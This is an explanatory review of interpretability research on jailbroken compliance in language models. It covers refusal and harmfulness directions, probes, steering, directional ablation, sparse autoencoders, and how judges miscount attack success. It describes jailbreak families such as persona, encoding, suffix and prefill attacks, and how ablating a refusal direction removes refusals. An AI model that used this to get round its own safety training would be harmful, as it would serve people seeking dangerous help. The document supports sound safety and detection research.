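# Do Jailbroken Answers Take a Different Internal Route from Ordinary Compliance and Refusal?

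## What is compared when a jailbroken answer is set beside a refusal and ordinary help?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request that it refuses when a user asks plainly. Companies train chat models both to follow instructions and to decline those that would help someone do harm, and jailbreaks still work by exploiting the tension between these aims. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports tests of eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% for requests in the form of known jailbreaks. In the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the rise was about 21 percentage points. That is a small sample, but much of the evidence about what happens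 inside models also comes from models of that size.

What happens inside a model when it gives a jailbroken answer is open to dispute. The model may fail to detect that the request is harmful, it may detect the harm and answer anyway, or it may produce the answer in some other way. The wording of the reply can't show which happened, because a model can give the same instructions whether or not it detected the harm. Researchers therefore record the numbers a model computes while producing a jailbroken answer and compare them with those from a refusal and from ordinary help. The results of this comparison depend heavily on which refusals and ordinary answers they choose.

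### One request, three replies

A user asks a chat model how to open the padlock on a neighbour's shed without the neighbour noticing, and the model refuses. A second user has lost a key and asks how to open the padlock on their own shed, and the model explains. This is ordinary compliance, a helpful answer to a harmless request with no attack. A third user wants to get into the neighbour's shed, puts the question inside a piece of fiction, and gets the explanation too. This is jailbroken compliance, and the fiction is the wrapper, the text that a jailbreak puts around a request. The two explanations might be nearly identical word for word.

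Jailbreaks come in several families, and not all of them use a wrapper:

- Persona and fiction attacks give the model a role to play or place the request in a story.
- Rewording attacks change the phrasing, tense, tone or language of a request and keep its aim.
- Encoding and code attacks hide the words of the request in a cipher or a programming task.
- Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, often gibberish to a reader, that a search algorithm tunes to make an answer more likely.
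- Prefilled replies supply the opening words of the model's own turn, so that the model continues an answer already under way.
- Many-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation.

Because jailbreaks vary, Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that any single account explains how they all work. One strategy may suppress something inside the model that another leaves unchanged, and a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about hacking. A result on persona attacks therefore needs to be tested on suffix attacks before anyone extends it to them.

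### From tokens to a reply

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out the step, which in words comes to

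new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Each layer adds to a token's vector without overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the text, and repeats the process until the reply ends. A token's activation can reflect the tokens before it but not those after it.

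Before a user's message reaches the model, software places it in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The last markers, between the request and the reply, are the assistant-start tokens, which many papers call post-instruction tokens. They are a convenient place to compare prompts because they are the same in every conversation with a given model, so any difference between their activations must come from the text that precedes them.

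Researchers often also read the model's activations at the end of the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and *HARC* (2026) both look for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and for refusal at the last token of the template. The position matters because a jailbreak could change what the model computes at one of these tokens and barely affect the other.

### Tools for reading activations and for changing them

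A direction is a line in activation space along which some property varies, and the usual way to find one takes nothing more than subtraction. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed, for every layer *l* and every assistant-start position *i*,

r(*l*, *i*) = μ(*l*, *i*) − ν(*l*, *i*),

where μ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and ν is the mean over the harmless ones. Picture two clouds of points. The vector r is an arrow from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful cloud, and the distance that a new activation lies along the arrow gives that activation a score.

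The arrow reflects every average difference between the clouds. Safety-trained models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so the harmful cloud consists almost entirely of refused requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reproduced a recipe meant to raise the share of answered requests in the harmful pool, but refused requests still made up at least 95% of the pool in 14 of 15 models. An arrow computed from such data may point towards harm, towards refusal, or somewhere between, whatever researchers call it.

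A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labeled activations, often a logistic regression with one weight for each number in the activation vector. They commonly report its quality as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A good score shows that a simple classifier can pick out the information at the token and layer the activations came from, but not what the rest of the model does with it.

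To learn that, researchers have to interfere. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, or subtracts it,

x′ = x + α r,

and lets the computation run on. If the model then refuses harmless requests, pushing along the direction is enough to cause refusal. Directional ablation, the form of ablation that recurs most often in this field, deletes the part of each activation that lies along the direction:

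x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. With x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If refusals disappear, the behaviour depended on that direction. Arditi and colleagues used both operations on 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters to argue that a single direction governs refusal.

Steering a model too strongly makes its output incoherent, and a careless score can count incoherent text as a successful attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports this problem in Zamba2-7B, a model that combines attention with a different mechanism for carrying information forward. Subtracting a refusal direction at high strength raised measured attack success to 100%, but a random direction of matched strength gave 85%, and fewer than half of the outputs under the random direction were coherent. At half the strength, every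 output was coherent, and attack success was 60% with the refusal direction and 5% with the random one. Only the comparison at half strength is good evidence that the refusal direction itself caused the effect.

Activation patching avoids some of the danger by using values the model actually computed. The researcher runs two prompts, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the behaviour carries over. If activations from a refused request restore refusal in a jailbroken run, the copied activations carry something that refusal depends on. A jailbreak may be many times longer than the plain request, so its tokens have no obvious counterparts in the request. Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip tokens of the plain request until the lengths match. The assistant-start tokens already match one to one, which is another reason so many experiments concentrate on them.

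The last common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits an activation into many features, each meant to represent one concept, with only a few active at once. Researchers can then ablate or patch individual features instead of a whole activation. But an SAE is trained to approximate activations and can lose information. In the SAE that *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the reconstructed activations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), so the features missed part of the signal. The label on a feature is also someone's interpretation of the texts that activate that feature.

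### Readable is not the same as used

Tiwari and colleagues set out to distinguish the features a probe uses from those the model relies on. They decomposed a probe for true and false statements into SAE features, then ranked the features by how much the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped it in 6% of cases, and ablating random features in 1%. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's output more than the shared ones did.

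That experiment concerns truth in one model, and its proportions may not hold for harm. But a similar gap between detection and control appears there. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention, Bosco and Srinivasan found that amplifying the direction their detector used to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones did not control refusal, while amplifying the plain difference in means did. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in which a single representation worked well for detection but poorly for steering. A monitor based on it caught every harmful prompt under a prefilled-reply attack, with no false alarms. When the researchers added the harm direction to the activations, the best settings brought refusal of harmful requests back to between 71% and 83%, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

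So when a probe detects harm in a jailbroken run, the harm signal may feed into the decision to refuse but be outweighed by something else, or it may never have fed into that decision. A failed intervention is also ambiguous. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested a model on medical questions and found that steering along a readable direction failed to correct its errors, but erasing the direction somewhat reduced its performance. The model was using the information, but not in a way that fixed steering could exploit.

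### The prompts a fair comparison needs

Comparing the jailbroken answer about the shed with one refusal and one helpful answer makes it hard to tell what distinguishes the jailbroken answer, because several things differ at once. A sound study needs five kinds of run.

| Prompt | Usual outcome | What the run contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Refusal | Proof that there was a refusal to reverse |
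| Plain harmless request | Ordinary compliance | The pattern of normal help |
| Wrapped harmful request | Jailbroken compliance | The case under study |
| Harmless request in the same wrapper | Help, sometimes refusal | The effect of the wrapper by itself |
| Wrapped harmful request that fails | Refusal | The same kind of wrapper and harm, with the other outcome |

Models don't always refuse a plain harmful request. In the MLCommons tests, about one in nine drew an unsafe reply without any attack. Such replies can't show how attacks work, so *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) began with 100 requests that each drew an explicit refusal when asked without a jailbreak.

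The most important control for a study to include is a harmless request in the same wrapper as the jailbreak. Suppose a probe perfectly separates 100 jailbroken runs, all with role-play wrappers, from 100 ordinary questions from everyday users. A rule that checks whether the prompt mentions a character would do the same, so the probe may not be detecting anything about harm. A study can test this by putting 100 harmless questions into the same role-play wrappers. If the probe fires on all of them, it is detecting the wrapper, and the first test could not have shown this because only the jailbroken prompts had wrappers.

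Bosco and Srinivasan measured how large this effect can be. Their detector, trained without examples wrapped in a jailbreak template, flagged 78% of harmless but edgy requests when they were wrapped. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 0%, and the detector still caught every wrapped harmful request. However, this fix did not work at one of the two sites they tested in Zamba2.

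Probes can also err in the other direction. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested three probes, one already released and two trained to match it on other models, on held-out requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. All three had been trained on plain harmful prompts. They caught between 96% and 100% of the plain harmful prompts in two other collections, but missed a substantial fraction of the wrapped requests. The model may no longer represent the wrapped requests as harmful, or the wrapper may shift all activations, harmful and harmless alike, so that the old dividing line is in the wrong place. Testing wrapped harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether harmful and harmless requests remain separable inside the wrapper.

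Differences in wording can also confound the comparison. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated public sets of harmful and harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy, but a classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They also rewrote the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping the grammar, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers paraphrased the same prompts to remove the telltale phrasing.

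Wang and colleagues conclude that probing mostly captures shallow patterns, which seems right about their probes but too strong about activations in general. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, so it may learn phrasing if phrasing is enough to separate them. On prompts that Bosco and Srinivasan matched for structure and wording, a classifier using only surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on Falcon-Mamba's activations scored 0.99. The evidence in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) falls in between. Its probes clearly outperformed word-based classification on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

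Better prompts remove much of the ambiguity. The dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) already included harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and adversarial forms. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tightened the design by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that shares as many of its words as possible. For example, a question about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes is paired with the same question about stage money. They then put both requests in the same wrapper, one of 261, so that only the request differs. Because they used base models without chat training and ended every example with the same refusal, their study can show whether harm remains readable inside a wrapper, but not why a chat model answers.

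Isolating what differs when a jailbreak succeeds requires a comparison with failed jailbreaks. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) take requests that the model refuses when unwrapped and group them by whether a given role-play wrapper removes the refusal. They put each request's harmless counterpart in the same group. Both sides of the comparison then include the wrapper and harmful requests. The groups may still differ in more than the outcome, because the requests that the model continues to refuse may cover different subjects from the others.

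A model under attack may also refuse for reasons other than the harmfulness of the request. Maple and colleagues point out that some systems may recognise the style of a jailbreak and decline it even when the request inside is benign. Three of the larger models they tested gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Their possible explanations include this kind of refusal and a failure to make sense of the transformed prompt.

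An internal signature of jailbroken compliance would have to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Many systems that their makers call jailbreak detectors flag attack prompts whether or not the attack succeeds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read model internals, and they state that their detection rates count attack prompts caught, not harmful outputs prevented. They also warn that a detector with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate for a particular family of attacks when its threshold is strict enough for use. A detector that scores failed and successful attacks alike is detecting the attack rather than the model's compliance.

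### Partial compliance and the choice of judge

This comparison requires identifying which answers were jailbroken, and many replies are hard to classify. If a user uses a jailbreak prompt to ask how to break into a neighbour's shed, the model might condemn trespassing and then give a working method. It might instead write a story about a burglar that contains no method, or explain how to protect a shed from thieves. None of these replies is a clean refusal, but only the first gives the user the method they wanted.

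Researchers differ on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues used two scores, one based on whether a reply contains stock refusal phrases and the other on whether a separate safety model classifies the content as harmful. Maple and colleagues rate a reply from 0 to 2 on two scales, whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it supplies usable help. A reply that condemns the act but gives a working method can therefore score low on the first scale and high on the second. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judging methods, had to reduce such grades to yes or no and counted "partially successful" as success.

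Bin Safi's experiment shows how much the number of replies counted as jailbroken can depend on the judge and on whether the count includes every reply not labelled a refusal. The experiment combined each of 100 requests with nine kinds of attack, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered the resulting 900 prompts. Eight language models then judged the replies under the same instructions, labelling each one refuse, evasive, comply or gibberish. Depending on the judge, between 1.0% and 24.8% of the replies were labelled comply, and between 38.4% and 61.4% received a label other than refuse.

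In a study of a model's internals, these labels determine which replies' activations go into the average. The strictest judge would put 9 replies in the jailbroken group, and the most lenient would put 223. Counting every non-refusal as a jailbreak would give between about 346 and 553. The mean activations of groups that differ this much could easily point in different directions.

Judges also exclude replies systematically. On fictional wrappers, Bin Safi's reference judge found 26 compliant answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, as judges, labelled none of the 26 as compliance and mostly labelled such answers evasive, apparently because the fictional style matched the instructions' description of evasion. A study that relied on either judge would contain no successful fiction attacks, so its results would in effect describe only the other attack families. For encoding attacks, the success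 rate depends on the definition of success. The reference judge labelled 99 of 100 replies as non-refusals and none as compliance, and many were garbled attempts at decoding. Encoding looks like the most successful attack in the set if every non-refusal counts as a success, but it never succeeds if only compliance counts.

None of these judges can be treated as ground truth. In Bin Safi's study, human labelers marked 27.1% of a sample of replies as compliant, while the reference judge marked 16.5% of the same replies. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges erred in the opposite direction, too readily labeling safe replies unsafe. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that two judges can disagree without either being mistaken, since they may be applying different definitions of success.

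The effect of a judge's errors is simple to work out. Let *a* be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of those that the judge catches, and FPR the share of other replies that it wrongly counts. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated judge scores as harmful answers, comes out as

reported rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

With invented values of *a* = 20%, TPR = 90% and FPR = 10%, the reported rate is 18% + 8% = 26%. That rate is only moderately off, but the group of supposed jailbreaks is affected more, because 8 of every 26, nearly a third, are refusals or empty answers. These pull the group's average activation towards the cases the researcher wants to distinguish it from. If the error rates vary with the attack, comparisons between attacks are also unreliable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a worked illustration in which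 two systems with the same true rate get reported rates of 46% and 60% solely because the judge errs differently on each.

Repeated attempts also complicate the comparison. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, and a 98% chance in 400. A study that keeps only the successful try is examining a rare event, and the natural comparison is with the many failed tries, which contain the same request.

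### A toy example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose researchers have found a clean harmfulness direction and a clean refusal direction, and they score each run on both. A detector fires when a score is above 2.

| Run | Harmfulness | Refusal | Harmfulness detector | Refusal detector | High harmfulness with low refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 4 | 4 | fires | fires | silent |
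| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | silent | silent | silent |
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 0.5 | fires | silent | fires |
| Jailbreak B | 0.5 | 0.5 | silent | silent | silent |

In jailbreak A, the model represents the request as harmful but does not refuse it. A harmfulness detector flags this jailbreak, but it also flags the request that the model refused without any help. The rule in the last column flags only A. Jailbreak B passes every check. Its two scores are almost the same as those of the harmless request, so a threshold low enough to catch it could also flag harmless requests that score slightly above zero.

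The table also shows the error that can result when a single direction mixes harmfulness and refusal. Suppose the researchers have only refused requests and harmless ones to learn from. The difference in means is (4, 4) − (0, 0) = (4, 4), which combines harmfulness and refusal in equal parts. Measured along this direction, with the harmless request at 0 and the refused request at 1, jailbreak A scores (4 × 4 + 0.5 × 4) / 32, or about 0.56. Anyone who had named the direction "harmfulness" would report that the jailbreak had nearly halved the model's recognition of harm, even though A has the same harmfulness score in the table as the refused request.

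Restoring refusal by steering is not evidence that the model had registered any harm. Adding 3.5 to the refusal score moves A to (4, 4) and B to (0.5, 4), and the model would refuse both, but it would also refuse the harmless request, now at (0, 3.5). B's low harmfulness score may mean that the attack hid the harm, or that the model represents this kind of harm along a direction nobody measured. If researchers raised B's harmfulness score to 4 and let the rest of the computation run, the refusal score might also rise or might stay the same. The scores in the table are not enough to predict which.

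## How does recognising harm lead a model to refuse?

In experiments on real models, strengthening the harm signal usually makes refusal more likely, and weakening it weakens the features that drive refusal. Recognising harm therefore contributes to the decision to refuse in the models studied. But the first influential account of refusal did not separate the harm signal from the refusal signal, and studies that try to separate them have reached different conclusions about how closely they are linked.

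### One direction that switches refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues gave that first account in 2024. They subtracted mean activations to get a candidate direction for every layer and assistant-start token, then tested the candidates on held-out prompts. Among those that caused refusal when added and barely changed replies to harmless requests when ablated, they chose the one for each model whose ablation removed the most refusal. They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token, or added it at the single layer it came from.

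Removing the direction made all 13 chat models, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction also seems to carry over between languages. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, 2025) reports that a refusal direction derived from one safety-aligned language works in others, and attributes this to the refusal vectors of different languages being parallel.

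These results show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but other directions might control it too. They also don't show what this one direction represents, because the average used to compute it didn't separate harm from refusal.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens that follow the request are deleted. This observation prompted the experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The template tokens contain nothing about the request, so the model seems to do part of the computation that leads to refusal while it processes them. That raises the question of what it has already computed by the last token of the request.

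To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers needed prompts where one occurred without the other. They collected plain requests, with no jailbreak, and sorted them by harmfulness and by whether the model refused. The activations for refused harmful requests formed one cluster, and those for answered harmless requests formed another. The researchers then tested which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. A harmful request that the model answered matches the first cluster in harmfulness and the second in outcome, while a harmless request that the model refused matches the second in harmfulness and the first in outcome.

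At the last token of the request, prompts the model handled wrongly clustered with prompts of the same harmfulness, whether the model went on to refuse or comply. At the last token of the template, they clustered with prompts that had the same outcome. The researchers also checked neighbouring positions, and prompts clustered by harmfulness only at the last request token.

The clusters might reflect subject and vocabulary rather than harm, because harmful requests share those too. The researchers therefore tried steering, with a harmfulness direction taken from the last request token and a refusal direction taken from the template. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only around 0.1. (In a space of 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so 0.1 is small but unlikely to be chance.) Yet adding either direction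 made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two.

The researchers therefore changed the question so that harm and refusal called for opposite words. After each request they asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their examples show the pattern:

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
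|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

The second row is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction is about harm, since a general push towards refusing would have strengthened the "No". The third row is weaker evidence, because an intervention that did nothing would also have left the answer at "No". The last row shows that the refusal direction can change an answer, since there it produced a denial that making a bomb could cause harm. That makes little sense if the direction carries a judgement of harm, but it is what we would expect if the direction promotes words of refusal.

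A reader of the researchers' post about the work reasonably objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it, so the refusal direction may not have produced a refusal at all. The researchers accepted that the effect may be shallower than declining to answer, and described the direction as one that elicits refusal tokens, whose meaning depends on the context. They added that without the forced choice, the steered model sometimes declines and sometimes answers with something like "No". The experiment therefore separates a harm signal from a signal for producing refusal-like words. It remains open whether these models also represent declining itself, beyond the words.

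### From harm features to refusal features

If the two signals are separate, something has to connect them. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the connection in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. From each layer, they took the ten SAE features most aligned with the refusal direction. They used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each feature affected the first word of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest effect.

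Yeo and colleagues repeated this for seven categories of harmful request and compared the lists. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They treat these as refusal features, and the features that appeared only in some categories as harm features. They based these labels on how widely a feature is shared and what happens when it is suppressed, which is safer than trusting a written description. But a feature for harm in general would also appear in all seven categories, so it would be mislabelled as a refusal feature.

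The main experiment pushed the harm features to negative values and measured the refusal features at the template tokens, where the refusal features are most active. They weakened by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large as the harm set weakened them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random set.

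So the harm features influence the refusal features, but they might also affect refusal by another path. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values, which blocks the path through the refusal features. In Llama this did little to stop refusal, which suggests that harm acts on refusal mainly through the shared refusal features. It had more effect in Gemma, and Yeo and colleagues think that some harm features there may influence refusal directly.

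The search was also biased, because it began with features that pointed along the refusal direction and so excluded any representation of harm that pointed elsewhere. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that this starting point may not be ideal and that their small feature sets may omit other features that matter. They also used SAEs trained on the base models, although they checked that these transferred well enough to the chat models.

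Models represent harm along more than one direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a technical report whose core experiments were run by Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace, tracks several subcategories of harm through the training of OLMo, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. The subcategories come to share a structured region of activation space but never merge into a single direction. This is consistent with many kinds of recognised harm feeding a smaller set of refusal features.

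The OLMo experiments also give some evidence of when the connection forms. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining, before the model has learned to behave as an assistant, steer the finished chat model a little, but directions from any later stage of training steer it much more effectively. These results are consistent with two explanations. Pretraining may supply a representation of harm and chat training may strengthen its effect on behaviour, or chat training may shift the representation so that the older direction no longer matches the one the model uses.

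### Searching for other refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by averaging and then tested whether it worked. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched directly for a direction that had the effects they wanted. They started with a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it towards three goals: adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They ran this search on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

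The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones and had less effect on other behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma-2-2B scored 55.8 unmodified, 47.8 with the averaged direction ablated and 51.4 with the optimised one ablated. On average across the models, the optimised direction reduced this side effect by 40%. Part of the averaged direction is therefore unrelated to refusal.

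Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that work. Given perpendicular basis directions b₁ to bₙ, they considered every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero.

These mixtures form a cone that spreads out from the origin. The condition on λ is needed because reversing a basis direction would turn a push towards refusal into a push away from it. In every model tested, the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions from which randomly sampled directions controlled refusal, though more of the samples worked poorly in cones with more dimensions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had cones with more dimensions.

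The researchers showed that five perpendicular directions need not be five separate mechanisms. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Being perpendicular guarantees only that deleting one direction leaves the other unchanged at that point in the computation. Later layers can read one direction and write to the other.

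The paper therefore uses a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent if ablating either one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. Several directions passed and still controlled refusal, each less effectively than the one before. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusal, and ablating four removed more than ablating the averaged direction. Combining averaged directions from different layers brought no such gain, as one would expect if they all represented the same mechanism.

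Still, an optimiser can find a way to change a model's behaviour that the model hardly uses on its own. The researchers addressed this by training suffixes, and found that text alone could weaken the first of the independent directions, so ordinary input can at least affect it. A more awkward limitation is that they used the averaged direction to generate the target replies for the search. Every new direction was therefore trained to reproduce the old one's effect, and the researchers say that these shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

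### Many directions, one knob

Models also refuse for different reasons. A user may ask for help with a crime, a summary of a missing file, or the model's childhood memories. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals grouped together, apart from refusals over missing information or abilities.

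Although these directions differ, adding them to a model mostly had similar effects on how often it refused. In the test set, each unsteered model refused exactly half of the prompts that called for refusal and half of the harmless ones. Adding any one of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. Most directions had a similar effect on Llama and Qwen. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised Llama's refusal rates only to 65% and 70% and barely changed Qwen's.

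The choice of direction did change how the model refused. The direction derived from questions that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it isn't. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several safety directions produced moral judgements or warnings about the law. Joad and colleagues conclude that steering along any of them works like a single control knob. The refusal rates were nearly identical partly because they steered so strongly, since the rates can't differ much when the model refuses almost everything. But they also report that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together at lower strengths, with the non-safety directions taking effect more gradually.

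Their SAE analysis suggests why. In Gemma and Llama, a small core of features recurred across the categories, accompanied by a long tail of features specific to one style or subject. Some simple geometry shows how this produces many directions and one knob. Let every refusal consist of a core part plus a part of its own, all perpendicular and of length 1, and write activations as (core, style A, style B). The two refusal directions are then

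A = (1, 1, 0) and B = (1, 0, 1),

and their cosine similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, inside the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding A or B raises the core by the same amount. If the core decides whether the model refuses, both directions turn the same knob, and the rest of the vector decides how the refusal sounds.

Removing a direction works differently. Ablating A from an activation equal to B leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half of the core remains, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. Ablating the average of A and B, (1, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5), with none of the core. Similarly, in the experiments, ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Directions from single categories usually reversed far fewer, and in Gemma none reversed more than about 14%.

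The removal results are not entirely consistent. Joad and colleagues write that ablating the direction from general safety refusals makes refusals of that kind collapse but leaves in place a third to a half of the refusals over missing information or abilities. But in their figures for the combined test pool, the same direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse. Single directions didn't always fail, since the one from wrongly refused harmless prompts reversed 73.5% in Qwen. The success of the mixed direction is the firmer finding, and it doesn't depend on how the discrepancy in the safety-refusal results is resolved.

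Some parts of a refusal direction don't help cause refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits such a direction into SAE features by comparing 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers. Seven features stood out, all related to tone: hedging, official language, politeness, the first person and apology. Only one, the feature that produces the opening word "As", accounted for the direction's causal effect, so much of the refusal direction in that model describes how refusals sound.

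The safety refusal direction probably has a limited scope. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models use their safety mechanisms to notice that a question has no valid answer. Across 22 comparisons in 11 models, the direction for recognising such a question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.087 with the safety refusal direction. The direction for responding appropriately to the flaw was just as far from the safety refusal direction, and was only partly aligned with the recognition direction, at 0.40. The gap between noticing a problem and acting on it therefore also exists for harmless questions.

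### How the two directions relate from layer to layer

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to trace the relation between harm and refusal through the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. An attention module consists of many parallel units called heads, and the researchers first identified the heads that refusal depends on most. They then ran harmful and harmless prompts twice, with those heads working and with them switched off. Write H and B for the activations on harmful and benign prompts with the heads on, and H₀ and B₀ for the same with the heads off. In outline, the two directions are

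harmfulness = H₀ − B₀

refusal = (H − H₀) − (B − B₀).

The first compares the prompts while the refusal heads are silent, so the difference should reflect harm alone. The second takes what the heads add on harmful prompts and subtracts what they add on harmless ones, which cancels the general disruption of switching heads off. (The researchers fitted probes to these differences instead of simply averaging them.)

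In early layers the two directions were almost exactly opposed, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers their similarity approached that of random pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret the early opposition as a reflex in which recognising harm suppresses the answer, and the later separation as what lets a model register harm without refusing. Some jailbreaks seem to lower the refusal signal more than the harm signal, which would fit that reading.

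A simpler effect could explain the strong opposition in the early layers. The second formula can be rearranged as (H − B) − (H₀ − B₀), so calculating the refusal direction involves subtracting the harmfulness direction. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie 10 units apart along some line with the heads off and 9 units apart with them on. The refusal direction is then 9 − 10 = −1 along that line, and its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction is −1. A slight shrinking of the gap would therefore produce the strong opposition even if it had nothing to do with refusing.

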